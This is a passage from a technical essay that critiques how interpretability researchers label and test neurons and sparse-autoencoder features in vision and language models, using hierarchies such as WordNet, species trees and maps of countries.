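Some of the "other" images probably show snowy mountains. Six neurons in the SUN2012 study share that label, and the reported percentages fit a pool with 20 images for each of the 63 other neurons, including the five with the same label. Removing those five neurons' images would lower the false firing rate only slightly, to about 49 per cent.

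Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler recognised that the confirmed labels had low purity and proposed attaching an error margin to each one. A neuron labelled "buffet" activates above 20 per cent of its maximum on 12.4 per cent of images without a buffet, and they wrongly infer that a detection above this threshold is wrong in at most about 12.4 per cent of cases. The 12.4 per cent is a share of the images without buffets, not of the detections. If 5 per cent of images show a buffet, at least 74 per cent of the detections are wrong, even if the neuron exceeds this threshold on buffet images as often as it exceeds zero.

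In their data, the share of other images that excite the crosswalk neuron falls from 28 per cent to 1.5 per cent when the threshold is raised from zero to 40 per cent of the neuron's maximum activation. However, that higher threshold is 4.36, and the median activation for crosswalk images in the 2023 test was 4.13, so the neuron would miss more than half of them.

Combining neurons reduced false firings with a smaller loss of correct ones. One of the "skyscraper" neurons fires on 99 per cent of skyscraper images and 55 per cent of others. Counting only images on which four related neurons all fire changes these rates to 81 and 13 per cent. If 5 per cent of the images show skyscrapers, purity (the share of counted images that show skyscrapers) rises from 9 to 24 per cent. However, this supports a claim about the group rather than the label on any one neuron.

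### Why a significant difference is not enough

The null hypothesis of the Mann-Whitney test is that a neuron's activations do not differ between images with the label and images without it. Rejecting it shows only that images with the label tend to activate the neuron more. The category claim is stronger, because it requires every image with the label to activate the neuron more than any image without it.

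A neuron can respond significantly more strongly to images for its label and still fire on most other images. The "central reservation" neuron had a mean activation of 7.43 on images for its label and 3.71 on others, with a p-value below 0.00001, but it fired on 85 per cent of the others. The "slope" neuron showed only a weak preference for its label. Its z-score of −2.03, from 35 slope images, implies that a random slope image excites it more than a random other image about 60 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent is chance. This difference was still significant, with a p-value of 0.02, and with enough images an even smaller difference would be too.

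Cliff's delta, a measure of effect size, avoids this dependence on the number of images. It is the chance that a random member of the category excites the neuron more than a random non-member, minus the chance of the reverse. It equals 1 when the category claim holds exactly and 0 when neither group tends to excite the neuron more. For the slope neuron it is about 0.2.

Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi (2026), in *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction*, added Cliff's delta to the Mann-Whitney test. They studied classifiers of plants and crop diseases, and their labels were measured properties of small image patches, such as texture and edge strength, instead of object names. On images not used for labelling, 13,164 of 48,013 neuron-property pairs (27.4 per cent) passed. The pass rate averaged 40.2 per cent in middle layers and 12.0 per cent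 in deep layers. These are still tests of association, but a pair can no longer pass on a small p-value alone.

### What the hierarchy adds

Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, compared the ADE20K labels with those from two other methods. CLIP-Dissect uses the image-and-text network CLIP to match a neuron's activations to words from a flat list of the 20,000 most common in English, and it needs no annotations. The other method gives GPT-4 the annotators' object lists for a neuron's positive and negative examples and asks it to name what sets the positive ones apart.

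| Method | Neurons with a confirmed label | Different confirmed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Induction | 20 | 19 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 8 | 5 |
| GPT-4 | 27 | 14 |

Dalal and colleagues favour Concept Induction because it produced the most varied labels and a person can follow the reasoner's steps. They also argue that a hierarchy offers labels at several levels of generality and gives the researcher more control than a word list. However, GPT-4 produced confirmed labels for more neurons than Concept Induction did. Varied labels are an advantage only if the neurons respond to different things, and several may respond to the same kind of scene.

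For neuron 3, for example, the labels that passed the test were "night table" from Concept Induction, "dresser" from CLIP-Dissect and "bedroom" from GPT-4. "Bedroom" is a natural candidate because it is one of the ten scenes the classifier was trained to recognise. Concept Induction was unlikely to find it because the researchers linked photographs to the hierarchy only through the objects in them, not the names of the scenes. Neuron 49 activated for 89 per cent of the images matching its Concept Induction label, "footboard and chain", and for 67 per cent of other images. With GPT-4's label, "bedroom", the figures were 96 and 36 per cent, although the two methods used different pools of other images.

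The comparison does not isolate the hierarchy's contribution, because the methods also differ in their use of annotations and in how they search for a label. A fairer test would run the same reasoner on the same photographs with the links between classes removed. Most of the confirmed labels are names of ordinary objects, such as "pillow" and "road", or pairs of such names. A flat list of the annotators' terms could have supplied them.

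The test also didn't use the hierarchy. The non-members were images retrieved for the other neurons' labels, mostly household objects and street scenes. The researchers could have used the reasoner to find each label's siblings and parent, and retrieved images for those too. Some non-members happened to be close negatives. Images for "central reservation" and "road and car" were among those that wrongly activated the crosswalk neuron, and Dalal and colleagues suggest that it may respond to other parts of roads. By contrast, scores based on the lowest common ancestor use the tree to measure how broad a unit's responses are.

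In a separate analysis, Dalal and colleagues trained simple classifiers to recognise each concept from all 64 activations at once. A linear classifier for "spatula" was 92 per cent accurate on new images, whereas the neuron labelled "spatula and nuts" fired on only 2.4 per cent of the images for that label. The layer therefore carried information about spatulas, but either the reasoner had given the label to the wrong neuron or no single neuron held that information.

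### Errors from image search

A search engine can supply images for almost any label, including ones that no annotated dataset covers, but nobody checked that the images matched the label. Dalal and colleagues published examples of crosswalk images that failed to activate neuron 1. Most were computer graphics, whereas the network had been trained on photographs. Another showed mostly sky and a crosswalk sign. Misses like these lower the response rate but don't show that the neuron fails to respond to real crosswalks.

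Words with several meanings cause a different problem. One of the lower-ranked labels for neuron 36 was "crapper and throne", apparently two slang terms for a toilet. The neuron fired on 58 per cent of the images for this label and on 79 per cent of other images. A search for "throne" probably returns royal seats, in which case the result is weak evidence of how the neuron responds to toilets.

Errors among the non-members have the opposite effect. A picture retrieved for "road and car" may well contain a crosswalk, and the study would then count a correct response as a false firing. Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler checked for this with 1,050 ADE20K photographs, after paying people to add missing annotations. The "central reservation" neuron fired on 45 per cent of the ADE20K photographs without a central reservation, compared with 85 per cent of the non-member Google images. Unnoticed central reservations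 in the Google images could explain part of the drop, but the two collections also differ in what they show. For "buffet", the rate was higher on ADE20K, at 40 per cent compared with 33. The crosswalk neuron exceeded 40 per cent of its maximum on 9.8 per cent of the ADE20K photographs without a crosswalk, compared with 1.5 per cent of the non-member Google images. An error rate measured on one collection therefore may not hold for another.

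Search engines also tend to put typical pictures first. A neuron could respond to the striped crossings that dominate the results and miss every other kind, with little effect on its response rate. Searching separately for each subtype listed in a taxonomy would expose such gaps.

### Generated images

Ji and colleagues generated their test images with a text-to-image model instead. Their method, Select-Hypothesize-Verify, first keeps neurons whose 99th-percentile activation is at least ten times the median, which removes neurons that respond to nearly everything. It then takes the 20 images that activate each neuron most, crops them to the most active region and clusters the crops. CLIP matches each cluster to entries in a flat list of concepts, so a neuron can receive several labels. The text-to-image model then generates new images from each label, and the score is the share of these that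 activate the neuron more strongly than 99 per cent of the original images did.

This threshold is much stricter than zero, so a neuron could not pass by firing on half of all images, as the snowy-mountain neuron does. Purity can still be low for a narrow label. The ImageNet validation set, which Ji and colleagues used to set the threshold for one network, has 50 images in each of 1,000 classes. A neuron that fires on the top 1 per cent of these images fires on 500, so at most a tenth of its firings can be on any one class.

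For that network, the average score was 86 per cent, compared with 58 per cent for CLIP-Dissect. Part of the gap arises because Ji and colleagues discarded every label that scored below the initial mean and then averaged the rest. Without this verification step, the average was 73 per cent, still well above CLIP-Dissect, though the selection step had also removed the least selective neurons.

Generated pictures avoid the mislabelled results of a web search, but they may not resemble the images the network normally receives. The average was 75 per cent for a network trained on satellite images and 84 per cent for one trained on ordinary scenes. The generated pictures differed visibly from real aerial views in perspective and texture. Ji and colleagues also switched off a neuron that responded most strongly to cats' eyes, and the network's accuracy fell mainly on cats and their relatives. The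 network was therefore using the neuron to recognise felines, though the verification step does not test images outside the labelled class, such as other animals' eyes.

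## Image features placed on the WordNet and species trees

A simpler method than Concept Induction labels a unit with the smallest category in the hierarchy containing all the leaves that make the unit fire. This category is the leaves' lowest common ancestor, and its position in the tree indicates how general the unit is.

*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (Olson, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) applied this procedure to DINOv2, an image network trained on unlabeled photographs. The tree comes from WordNet. Each of the 1,000 classes in the image collection ImageNet is a WordNet category, so the classes form the leaves and WordNet provides the categories above them, such as "dog" above the breeds.

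### From a set of classes to a category

Let C be the set of classes on which a feature fires, and L(h) the set of ImageNet classes below a category h. The lowest common ancestor is the category h with the smallest L(h) that includes all of C. Olson and colleagues then compute two numbers:

height = (1 / |C|) × Σ dist(c, h), summed over the classes c in C,

node coverage = |C| / |L(h)|.

Here dist(c, h) is the number of links between the class and the ancestor, so height is the average of this distance. They call node coverage "ontological coverage".

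ImageNet has roughly 400 animal classes, 59 of them birds. Suppose a feature fires on all 59 bird classes and nothing else. Its ancestor is "bird" and its coverage is 1. If it also fires on one butterfly class, the ancestor moves up three links, from "bird" past "vertebrate" and "chordate" to "animal", because no lower category contains both birds and butterflies. The feature now fires on 60 of roughly 400 classes, so its coverage falls to about 0.15.

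| Classes on which the feature fires | Lowest common ancestor | Node coverage |
|---|---|---|
| All 59 birds | bird | 1.00 |
| 58 of the birds | bird | 0.98 |
| All 59 birds and one butterfly | animal | 0.15 |
| 7 birds from different branches | bird | 0.12 |
| One bird | that bird | 1.00 |
| All 1,000 classes | the root of the tree | 1.00 |

Missing one bird lowers the feature's score by 0.02, while adding one butterfly lowers it by 0.85. An almost perfect bird detector that includes the butterfly therefore scores about the same as a feature that misses most birds. The seven-bird feature is real, and *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a companion paper by the same group, reports its coverage as 0.119 (7/59).

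The problem is that the procedure requires the ancestor h to contain every class in C. Node coverage therefore equals the IoU of C and L(h). A more forgiving rule would choose the category with the highest IoU with C, even if it didn't contain every class. The feature with the butterfly would then keep the label "bird", with a score of 59/60, or 0.98.

The perfect scores in the last two rows of the table mean little. A feature that fires on a single class always scores 1, because the class is its own ancestor. A unit that fires on everything also scores 1. Olson and colleagues acknowledge the problems with single classes and stray classes, so they consider coverage together with height.

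Both numbers also depend on what counts as firing on a class, and the paper gives no threshold. If one activating photograph were enough, a single mislabelled picture could add a stray class. Under a stricter rule, a feature could still get full credit for a class while missing many of its photographs.

### How many DINOv2 features match a category

Olson and colleagues trained an SAE with 12,288 features on each of DINOv2's 40 layers. The input was the class token, a list of 1,536 numbers that summarises the whole image. They compared the SAE features with random directions and with the 1,536 original neurons in each layer.

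| Units | Number | Coverage above 0.75 | Coverage above 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 491,520 | 593 | 479 |
| Random vectors | 491,520 | 6 | 6 |
| Original neurons | 61,440 | 0 | 0 |

About one SAE feature in 1,000 has a coverage above 0.99, which is 80 times the rate for random vectors. None of the 61,440 original neurons has coverage that high. About 60 would if they matched the SAE features' rate, but at the random vectors' rate we would expect fewer than one, so the neurons may be no worse than random directions.

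The published counts combine features that fire on one class with features that match a group. A separate figure is available only for layer 36, which has 90 features that fire on several classes and have a coverage of exactly 1. These match groups such as whales, woodwind instruments, warships and elasmobranchs (sharks and rays). The whole network therefore has between 90 and 479 features that match a group.

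Random vectors are a lenient control, because SAE features fire on few images by design, and a unit that fires on few classes might match a small category by luck. In a strict tree with 1,000 leaves, at most 500 of the 499,500 possible pairs of leaves can form a category. A unit that fired on two random classes would therefore match a category at most 0.1 per cent of the time, and larger random sets would match less often. The rate at layer 36 is 90 in 12,288, or 0.7 per cent, which is too high for this kind of luck to explain, though a stricter control would repeat the whole procedure on an untrained network.

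The share is still small, but much of the shortfall can be explained without any fault in the features. The total includes early layers, where few SAE features fire at all. There are also far more features than categories. A strict tree with 1,000 leaves has at most 999 categories above them, so even one feature for every category would make up only 8 per cent of a layer's SAE. If the 90 features at layer 36 all match different categories, the SAE dictionary there covers at least 9 per cent of the categories. Features for snow, stripes or close-up photographs would also score badly on this tree, even if nothing were wrong with them.

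A perfect score is also weaker evidence for some labels than for others. ImageNet's only whales are the grey whale and the orca. A feature that fires on both and on nothing else scores 1, but it might not fire on a sperm whale or a dolphin. "Whale" and "cetacean" contain the same two ImageNet classes, so the test cannot distinguish between them. The test gives stronger evidence about what a feature excludes. To score 1 for elasmobranchs, a feature must not fire on any other class, including the reef fish that share their surroundings, so a feature for underwater scenes would fail. Olson and colleagues also mapped which parts of the photographs drive the whale feature, and in their examples it was the animals rather than the sea.

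The companion paper follows the same measures from layer to layer. In the early layers the class token carries almost no information about the image: a simple classifier cannot use it to recognise the classes, and an SAE can reconstruct it with very few active features. At layer 24, most features fire either on a single class or on many dissimilar ones, and the seven-bird feature is an exception. Features with high coverage become more common at layers 28, 32 and 36. (The paper's discussion section puts the stronger alignment in the early layers, which contradicts its own results.)

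This pattern does not show that DINOv2 recognises species before it groups them, because the class token collects information from the rest of the network layer by layer and may receive the groups late. The study also covers only one network. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, tested several kinds of SAE on images and found that good hierarchical structure remains hard to establish.

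### Nested features and the ranks of life

Biologists' trees have named ranks, so researchers can also test whether broad features correspond to high ranks and narrow features to low ones. Pach and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, using photographs from iNaturalist, a website where people post and identify sightings of wild organisms. *Benchmarking Representation Learning for Natural World Image Collections* (Van Horn, Cole and colleagues, 2021) describes the dataset, which has 10,000 species and about 2.7 million training photographs. Each species has exactly one place in the dataset's tree, which has more than 16,000 nodes according to *GHiML* (2026), a paper on classifying images of the sea floor.

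Pach and colleagues used a Matryoshka SAE, which is trained to rebuild each activation several times, first with only a small group of features and then with larger groups that contain the earlier ones. Training pushes the few features in the smallest group to capture as much of each activation as possible, which should make them broad. Pach and colleagues chose groups of 3, 16, 69, 359 and 1,536 features to match the tree's levels from kingdom to family.

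For each feature, they took the 16 photographs that activated it most, found the lowest common ancestor of every pair, and averaged their depths. Depth 1 is a kingdom, 2 a phylum, 3 a class, 4 an order, 5 a family, 6 a genus and 7 a species. They also computed a similarity score for each feature, which is higher when another network produces similar representations of the images that activate the feature.

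| Group size | Intended rank | Average ancestor depth | Average similarity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | kingdom | 3.33 | 0.06 |
| 16 | phylum | 2.92 | 0.08 |
| 69 | class | 3.85 | 0.09 |
| 359 | order | 3.86 | 0.16 |
| 1,536 | family | 4.06 | 0.24 |

They conclude that depth correlates with level and that the SAE's hierarchy "can be aligned with human-defined hierarchy". The five average depths are nearly in the right order, and a random order would come this close to a perfect ranking about 4 per cent of the time. But the trend is shallow. Average depth increases by 0.73 from the first group to the last, while the intended rank drops by four levels. The third and fourth groups differ by only 0.01. Average depth falls from the first group to the second, although the first group has only three features, so one unusual feature could account for that.

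An average depth near 3 is hard to interpret because it may come from a feature for a class, such as birds, or from a feature for two unrelated species. Suppose half of a feature's top 16 photographs show one species of oak and half show one species of beetle. Of the 120 pairs, 56 are of the same species, at depth 7, and 64 have no common ancestor below the root, at depth 0. The average is 3.27, close to the first group's 3.33. Reporting the spread of the 120 depths as well as their mean would distinguish these cases.

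Using only the top 16 photographs also makes broad features look narrow. A feature that fires on all animals might fire most strongly on birds, so its top photographs would suggest that it detects only birds. This bias is likely to be worst in the small groups, whose features are meant to be broad, so it would flatten the trend. Olson and colleagues' procedure can instead make a narrow feature look broad, because it counts every class on which the feature fires, even a single stray one.

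The similarity score rises from 0.06 to 0.24, more steadily than the depth does. Features in the larger groups seem to be more visually specific, but this extra specificity corresponds only loosely to biological rank.

### Which tree to use

A feature in an image network can only respond to what the photographs show, but WordNet groups words by meaning, and some of its categories have no common appearance. For example, *BREEDS* (2020), which builds image tests from ImageNet's hierarchy, notes that WordNet puts both umbrellas and roofs under "covering". The lack of a feature for coverings should therefore hardly count as a failure of the network.

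WordNet's levels are also uneven. According to *BREEDS*, the part of the tree under "dog" is 25 times the size of the part under "cat", so a height of three links can mean a small difference among dogs and a large one elsewhere. Some categories also have more than one parent. WordNet places the greyhound under both "hound" and "racer", an animal that races, as *Webly Supervised Semantic Embeddings for Large Scale Zero-Shot Learning* (2020) mentions. If a feature fired on greyhounds and on another racing animal, its lowest common ancestor could be "racer" or something much broader, depending on which links the researcher kept.

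Several groups have repaired the WordNet tree. *BREEDS* removed categories such as "covering", moved categories of similar specificity to the same level and gave each one a single parent. In a test of the result, people saw photographs from two unnamed categories and sorted new photographs into them. They did better with the repaired categories than with categories taken directly from WordNet. *Free-Grained Hierarchical Visual Recognition* (2025) cuts ImageNet down to three levels, with 20 basic categories such as "dog", 127 below them and 505 at the bottom. Either tree would be a fairer test of an image feature than the original, but both involve human judgement about which things look alike.

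Even a repaired tree can mix several ways of grouping. The *BREEDS* categories, which *Self-Supervised Classification Network* (2021) lists, include "aquatic bird", a group based on habitat, and "bony fish", a scientific group. They also separate "monkey" from "ape", which follows everyday English but not evolution, because the monkeys of Africa and Asia are more closely related to apes than to the monkeys of South America.

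The iNaturalist tree is more consistent, but it isn't strictly evolutionary either, because it uses the traditional ranks. In the class names that *Reconstructing Training Data From Real World Models Trained with Transfer Learning* (2024) reproduces, the Nile crocodile belongs to Reptilia and the black-footed albatross to Aves, two separate classes of chordates. Yet crocodiles are more closely related to birds than to lizards. A feature that fired on exactly the crocodiles and birds would match a complete branch of the evolutionary tree, but its ancestor on iNaturalist's tree would be all of Chordata, so its coverage would be low.

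Biological databases also disagree with one another. For *BioCLIP 2*, Gu, Stevens and colleagues (2025) assembled 214 million images of organisms from several providers. The images came with 1.36 million different taxonomic entries, which fell to about 952,000 after the team removed synonyms, provisional names and the like.

Networks also group organisms by appearance and habitat, even when they learn only from biologists' names. BioCLIP 2 learned to match images with the names and taxonomic positions of species, but its internal representation also orders Darwin's finches by beak size and places species with similar habitats close together. It represents sex and life stage too, which are not in the labels, mostly in directions separate from those that distinguish species. A feature for juvenile animals would be accurate and useful, but it would not correspond to any category in a species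 tree.

### When the feature and the tree disagree

By the shortest path through WordNet, a whale is 7 nodes from a human and 11 from a shark. *Combinaison d'information visuelle, conceptuelle, et contextuelle pour la construction automatique de hierarchies* (2013), which gives these distances, points out that they make sense in biology but not for describing pictures. If a feature fires on whales and sharks but not on humans, the label "mammal" is wrong, but the feature may still match a category that the tree does not contain, such as large sea animals.

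Whether a mismatch counts against the label depends on what the label means. "Mammal" has the same members in every modern biological tree, so a feature that misses whales and bats has failed to encode mammals. WordNet has a category for fish that includes both sharks and trout. iNaturalist has no such category because sharks and trout belong to separate classes, and the smallest category that contains both also contains birds and mammals. A perfect fish feature would have a coverage of 1 on WordNet and a low score on iNaturalist. The low score would count against a claim that the feature follows the biological ranks, but not against the label "fish".

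There is a risk that a researcher will rescue any label by switching trees. The way to prevent this is to test the new label on animals about which the possible labels disagree:

| Animal | Mammal | Fish | Shaped like a fish | Lives in the sea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | yes | no | no | no |
| Whale | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Shark | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Carp | no | yes | yes | no |
| Seahorse | no | yes | no | yes |
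| Jellyfish | no | no | no | yes |

No two columns are the same, so a feature's responses to these six animals can match at most one of the four labels. Sharks and humans alone would separate "mammal" from the other three labels, but not those three from one another. If a researcher proposes "lives in the sea" after seeing a feature fire on whales and sharks, the feature's responses to seahorses, jellyfish and carp could still refute that label. A feature that matches none of the columns needs a different label or has no simple one.

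### Traits that are not in the species labels

Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for features that correspond to parts and markings rather than to species. They trained SAEs on DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2, using its activations for small patches of each image instead of its summary of the whole image. In one experiment, they trained an SAE on about 56,000 photographs of fish without labels for body parts. They then checked its features against photographs where people had marked ten parts, such as the head, eye and dorsal fin.

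For seven of the ten parts, some feature had an average precision of at least 0.3, and the mean over all ten was 0.54. Average precision combines purity and response rate over all thresholds, and 1 is perfect. The SAE recovered small or rare parts less well than parts that take up more of the photographs. The procedure based on common ancestors can mislabel these features. A feature for dorsal fins would fire on photographs of nearly every kind of fish, so its ancestor would be "fish" and its coverage close to 1, even though "fish" is the wrong label. To find the right label, the tester has to check where in the image the feature fires.

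Beattie and colleagues also ran an experiment on *Heliconius* butterflies. Two species in this genus, *H. erato* and *H. melpomene*, have evolved to resemble each other, and in each region the local subspecies of one closely matches that of the other. A feature for the shared wing pattern would fire on members of both species and miss other subspecies of each, so it would fit the species tree badly. They searched instead for features that tell the two species apart. For each of three look-alike pairs, they ranked the features by the absolute value of Cliff's delta, which they call "selectivity", and a butterfly specialist on the team examined the top five.

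In each pair, three to five of the top five features matched a trait that biologists already use to tell the butterflies apart, such as the fringe of the hindwing or the position of a red patch on the forewing. The ranking used the species labels, but the SAE was given no information about which traits mattered. The evidence is limited because it rests on 15 features and the judgement of one specialist, who was also an author. Beattie and colleagues present the result as the rediscovery of known traits and leave the search for unknown ones to future work.

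One of these features, which responds to the shape of the rays on the hindwing, also revealed an error in the data. The butterfly labelled *H. melpomene* that activated it most strongly was actually an *H. erato*. An automatic comparison with the species labels would have counted this butterfly as the feature's mistake.

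## CLIP's region neurons and the map of the world

Unlike a species tree, which links kinds to broader kinds, a map links places to the larger places that contain them. In 2021, a team at OpenAI described neurons in CLIP that seem to follow this geographic structure. CLIP has two networks, one for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers. Training on pictures and captions from the internet makes the two lists similar when the caption belongs to the picture and dissimilar when it doesn't.

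In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied the last convolutional layer of the image network in four versions of CLIP. They inspected 50 neurons and judged 76 per cent of them interpretable, while another 18 per cent responded to several recognisable things. The image network had learned to read words in the Latin alphabet, so the team could test a neuron on a word by showing the network an image of that word.

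### What region neurons respond to

A region neuron responds to many kinds of content that people associate with one part of the world. These include country and city names, architecture, well-known people, clothing, wildlife, the local script and the faces of the most common ethnic group. Many region neurons also fire over the corresponding part of an unlabeled world map, most strongly around distinctive coastlines such as the Gulf of Carpentaria for Australia and the Gulf of Guinea for Africa.

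The regions vary greatly in size. A Northern Hemisphere neuron responds to moose, bears, conifers and the top third of a world map, while another neuron covers only the West Coast of the United States. The regions also differ between versions of CLIP. Every version has a neuron for Australia, but some have none for the United Kingdom, and British content seems to activate their Europe neuron instead. Some have a single Africa neuron, while the version the team studied most closely has three.

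A neuron's response to a region on a map is, on its own, weak evidence that the neuron represents that region. For example, a neuron for entrepreneurship fires over California. Goh and colleagues therefore recommend checking that a neuron fires over the same region on several maps and also responds to the names of places there. This check can still mislead if the tester tries only a few names. A neuron for angels responds to California on a map and to the words "Los Angeles", so the tester would have to try the names of other Californian cities to find out that it doesn't represent California.

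### Counting region neurons with a word list

To estimate how many neurons are regional, the team compiled a list of geographic words: the names of continents, countries, provinces and cities, the matching adjectives and names for inhabitants, and currencies. They then found the five English words that activated each neuron most strongly. In the version of CLIP they studied most closely, all five words were geographic for 64 neurons, or 2.5 per cent of the layer. In the other versions, the share was between 2 and 4 per cent.

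This rule misses neurons whose top words suggest a place without naming it, such as "hockey" for Canada or "Volkswagen" for Germany. The team therefore grouped the neurons by how many of their five top words were geographic, and estimated what share of each group was regional. By this estimate, about 4 per cent of the layer (roughly 100 neurons) is regional on a conservative definition, and up to 8 per cent (roughly 200) on a liberal one. The figure depends on whether the count includes neurons that respond to other things as well as a region.

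Chance does not explain the 64 neurons. Even if a tenth of all English words were geographic, five random words would all be geographic only once in 100,000 draws, and the layer has only about 2,560 neurons. But the list is not a test of which region a neuron encodes, since a neuron whose top words were "Ghana", "Oslo", "yen", "Texan" and "Lima" would also count as regional.

### The East Africa neuron

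When the team coloured a map by how strongly each country's name activated each of the three Africa neurons, the neurons seemed to favour different parts of the continent. They chose one, which they call the East Africa neuron, for closer study. They divided its range of activations, from the most negative to the most positive, into equal intervals and collected a fixed number of images from each. A person then sorted more than 400 images into categories without knowing how strongly each one had activated the neuron. The team plotted the results as conditional probabilities,

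P(category | activation in the interval),

which is the share of images in each interval that belong to each category. They made similar plots for a Donald Trump neuron and for one that they link to mental illness.

The strongest activations came mostly from flags, country names and other national symbols, including maps, internet domain endings, television networks and mobile phone companies. Most of the images that produced medium activations seemed to do so because of the ethnicity of the people in them. Goh and colleagues suggest this is because any picture of a person gives weak evidence about the region, whereas a flag gives strong evidence but appears in few pictures.

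The activation that counts as firing therefore determines which label fits. To find the purity of a label above a threshold, the tester has to weight each interval by the number of images that fall in it:

purity = Σ n_b p_b / Σ n_b.

Here n_b is the number of images in interval b, p_b is the share of them that fit the label, and the sums run over the intervals above the threshold. The weights matter because medium activations are much more common than strong ones. The following invented numbers show the effect.

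| Activation | Images | National symbols | People of African descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 100 | 90% | 5% |
| Medium | 2,000 | 10% | 70% |
| Medium or strong | 2,100 | 14% | 67% |

"National symbols" is the better label if only strong activations count as firing, but "people of African descent" is much better if medium activations count too. Someone who took 100 images from each interval and did not weight them would get 50 per cent for national symbols and 37.5 per cent for people of African descent, and would pick the wrong label for the lower threshold.

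The better threshold depends on the purpose. The strongest activations have the largest effect on CLIP's output for any one image. Medium activations matter more for understanding what the neuron contributes across ordinary photographs, because they are much more common.

Goh and colleagues point out that these plots measure purity, not response rate. If the neuron fails to fire on most pictures of Kenya, those pictures fall near zero with a huge number of unrelated images, and the plot hardly changes. To measure the response rate, the tester has to collect images by category first. The team did this for the Donald Trump neuron by searching for photographs of 11 named people speaking at a microphone and comparing the neuron's activations across them.

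The label "East Africa" is also a problem because, according to the plot's caption, the country name that most activates this neuron is Ghana, which is in West Africa. Any threshold low enough to include an East African country's name would also include Ghana, so the literal category claim fails for country names at every threshold. The neuron may respond to a larger part of Africa, or the team may have mislabeled it. They write that they lacked the cultural knowledge to appreciate the differences between the three neurons, but checking the label against a list of countries by subregion would have been enough to find this mismatch.

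### Cities inside a region

CLIP's Europe neuron fires for the names of European cities. Its United States neuron generally does not fire for an American city if a narrower neuron, such as the West Coast neuron, covers it. This may be absorption.

No single reading of a region label fits both neurons. If "United States" includes the country's cities, the United States neuron should fire on Los Angeles, but it doesn't. If the label refers only to the country as a whole, this is no longer an error, but then "Europe" should refer only to the continent as a whole, and the Europe neuron's firing on "Paris" is an error. A tester who chose the reading separately for each neuron could pass both labels, so the tester has to choose one reading for all region neurons before seeing the results.

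### A test based on a list of countries

Goh and colleagues did not run the test proposed here. A standard United Nations list divides Africa into five subregions. Eastern Africa contains 18 UN member states, and the 36 in the other four subregions serve as close negatives. Countries on other continents would be easier negatives.

The tester can test the neuron on every country name on the list, so the node coverage for names is exact. If the claim is that the neuron fires on at least 90 per cent of East African names, it can miss only one of the 18. The tester could do the same with flags and with country outlines on an unlabelled map, but street scenes and pictures of people would need a sample from each country. Each kind of input should have its own score, since a neuron might pass on names and fail on street scenes.

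A few well-chosen inputs can separate the likely labels.

| Input | East Africa | Africa | People of African descent | Any national symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word "Kenya" | yes | yes | no | yes |
| The word "Ghana" | no | yes | no | yes |
| The flag of Norway | no | no | no | yes |
| A Nairobi street with no people or writing | yes | yes | no | no |
| A Black family in Canada | no | no | yes | no |

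The street and the family are especially useful because photographs usually show a place together with its inhabitants. Without these two cases, a neuron for ethnicity could be mistaken for a neuron for a region.

Countries with similar names in different regions are another set of close negatives. Goh and colleagues found a neuron that responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, apparently because the words look alike. On the UN list, Zambia, Malawi and Mauritius are in Eastern Africa, while the similarly spelled Gambia, Mali and Mauritania are in Western Africa. A neuron that fires on both members of such a pair may be responding to the spelling rather than the region.

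The tester should set two thresholds in advance, one for medium and one for strong activations, using images excluded from the rest of the test. If the label passes at only one threshold, the tester should report which.

#### Borders

The UN's statisticians group countries for convenience, and other lists group them differently. The UN list puts Mozambique and Zimbabwe in Eastern Africa, though many people would call them southern African. It puts the Democratic Republic of the Congo in Middle Africa, but the country belongs to the East African Community, a regional bloc. One solution is to base the main score on countries whose region is the same on all the common lists, such as Kenya and Ghana, and to report the others separately. If a neuron doesn't respond to Zimbabwe, that would then count as a mismatch with the UN's category but not as evidence against the neuron's East Africa label.

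Labels that involve disputed territories are harder to test because governments disagree about which country the territories belong to. Goh and colleagues describe one CLIP neuron as covering Israel/Palestine, and anyone testing a narrower label for it would have to choose a border. They can score the label under each version of the border, but if the results differ, the test has not shown whether the label is correct.

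#### Food, wildlife and other associations

A list of countries is not enough to check whether a Canada neuron should fire on hockey or an Australia neuron on Vegemite. Some other associations can be checked against published sources, such as registries of the internet domain endings assigned to countries and zoologists' maps of where species live. The species maps also show which animals are too widespread to distinguish one region from another. Lions live in both Kenya and South Africa, so a picture of a lion does not distinguish Eastern from Southern Africa.

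Other associations come from what people write in captions. Goh and colleagues found that a neuron for immigration also fires for Latin America and that one for terrorism fires for the Middle East, links they describe as Americentric or even racist. If a region label covers every association of this kind, hardly any firing could show that the label is wrong. A narrower claim that lists the kinds of input it covers, such as names, flags and maps, can be tested.

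### Cities, countries and continents in language models

Later researchers looked for geography in language models, where the inputs are place names in text. *Geographic and Geopolitical Biases of Language Models* (2022) identified "expert units" for countries. For India, the researchers ranked neurons by how well they separate sentences about India from random other sentences. This test is easy, because a neuron that responds to every country would also do well. Sentences about Pakistan and Bangladesh would have been a better comparison.

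*Geospatial Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (De Sabbata, Mizzaro and Roitero, 2025) uses spatial autocorrelation, which measures whether nearby places have similar values, to test whether features for place names follow geography. Its data include GeoNames, a free worldwide list of places. This test can show that a feature's activations have a geographic pattern, but not that the pattern stops at a particular border. For example, a feature whose activation fades gradually from Portugal to Poland would have high autocorrelation but match no country.

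*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model uses such features. Its benchmark includes 3,552 cities, each with its country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude. It uses the same kind of swap as the earlier audit of GPT-2 XL. The test takes the features that supposedly encode the continent and copies them from "Tokyo is a large city" into "Paris is in the continent of", which should change the answer from Europe to Asia. After the same swap, the model should still complete "People in Paris speak" with French.

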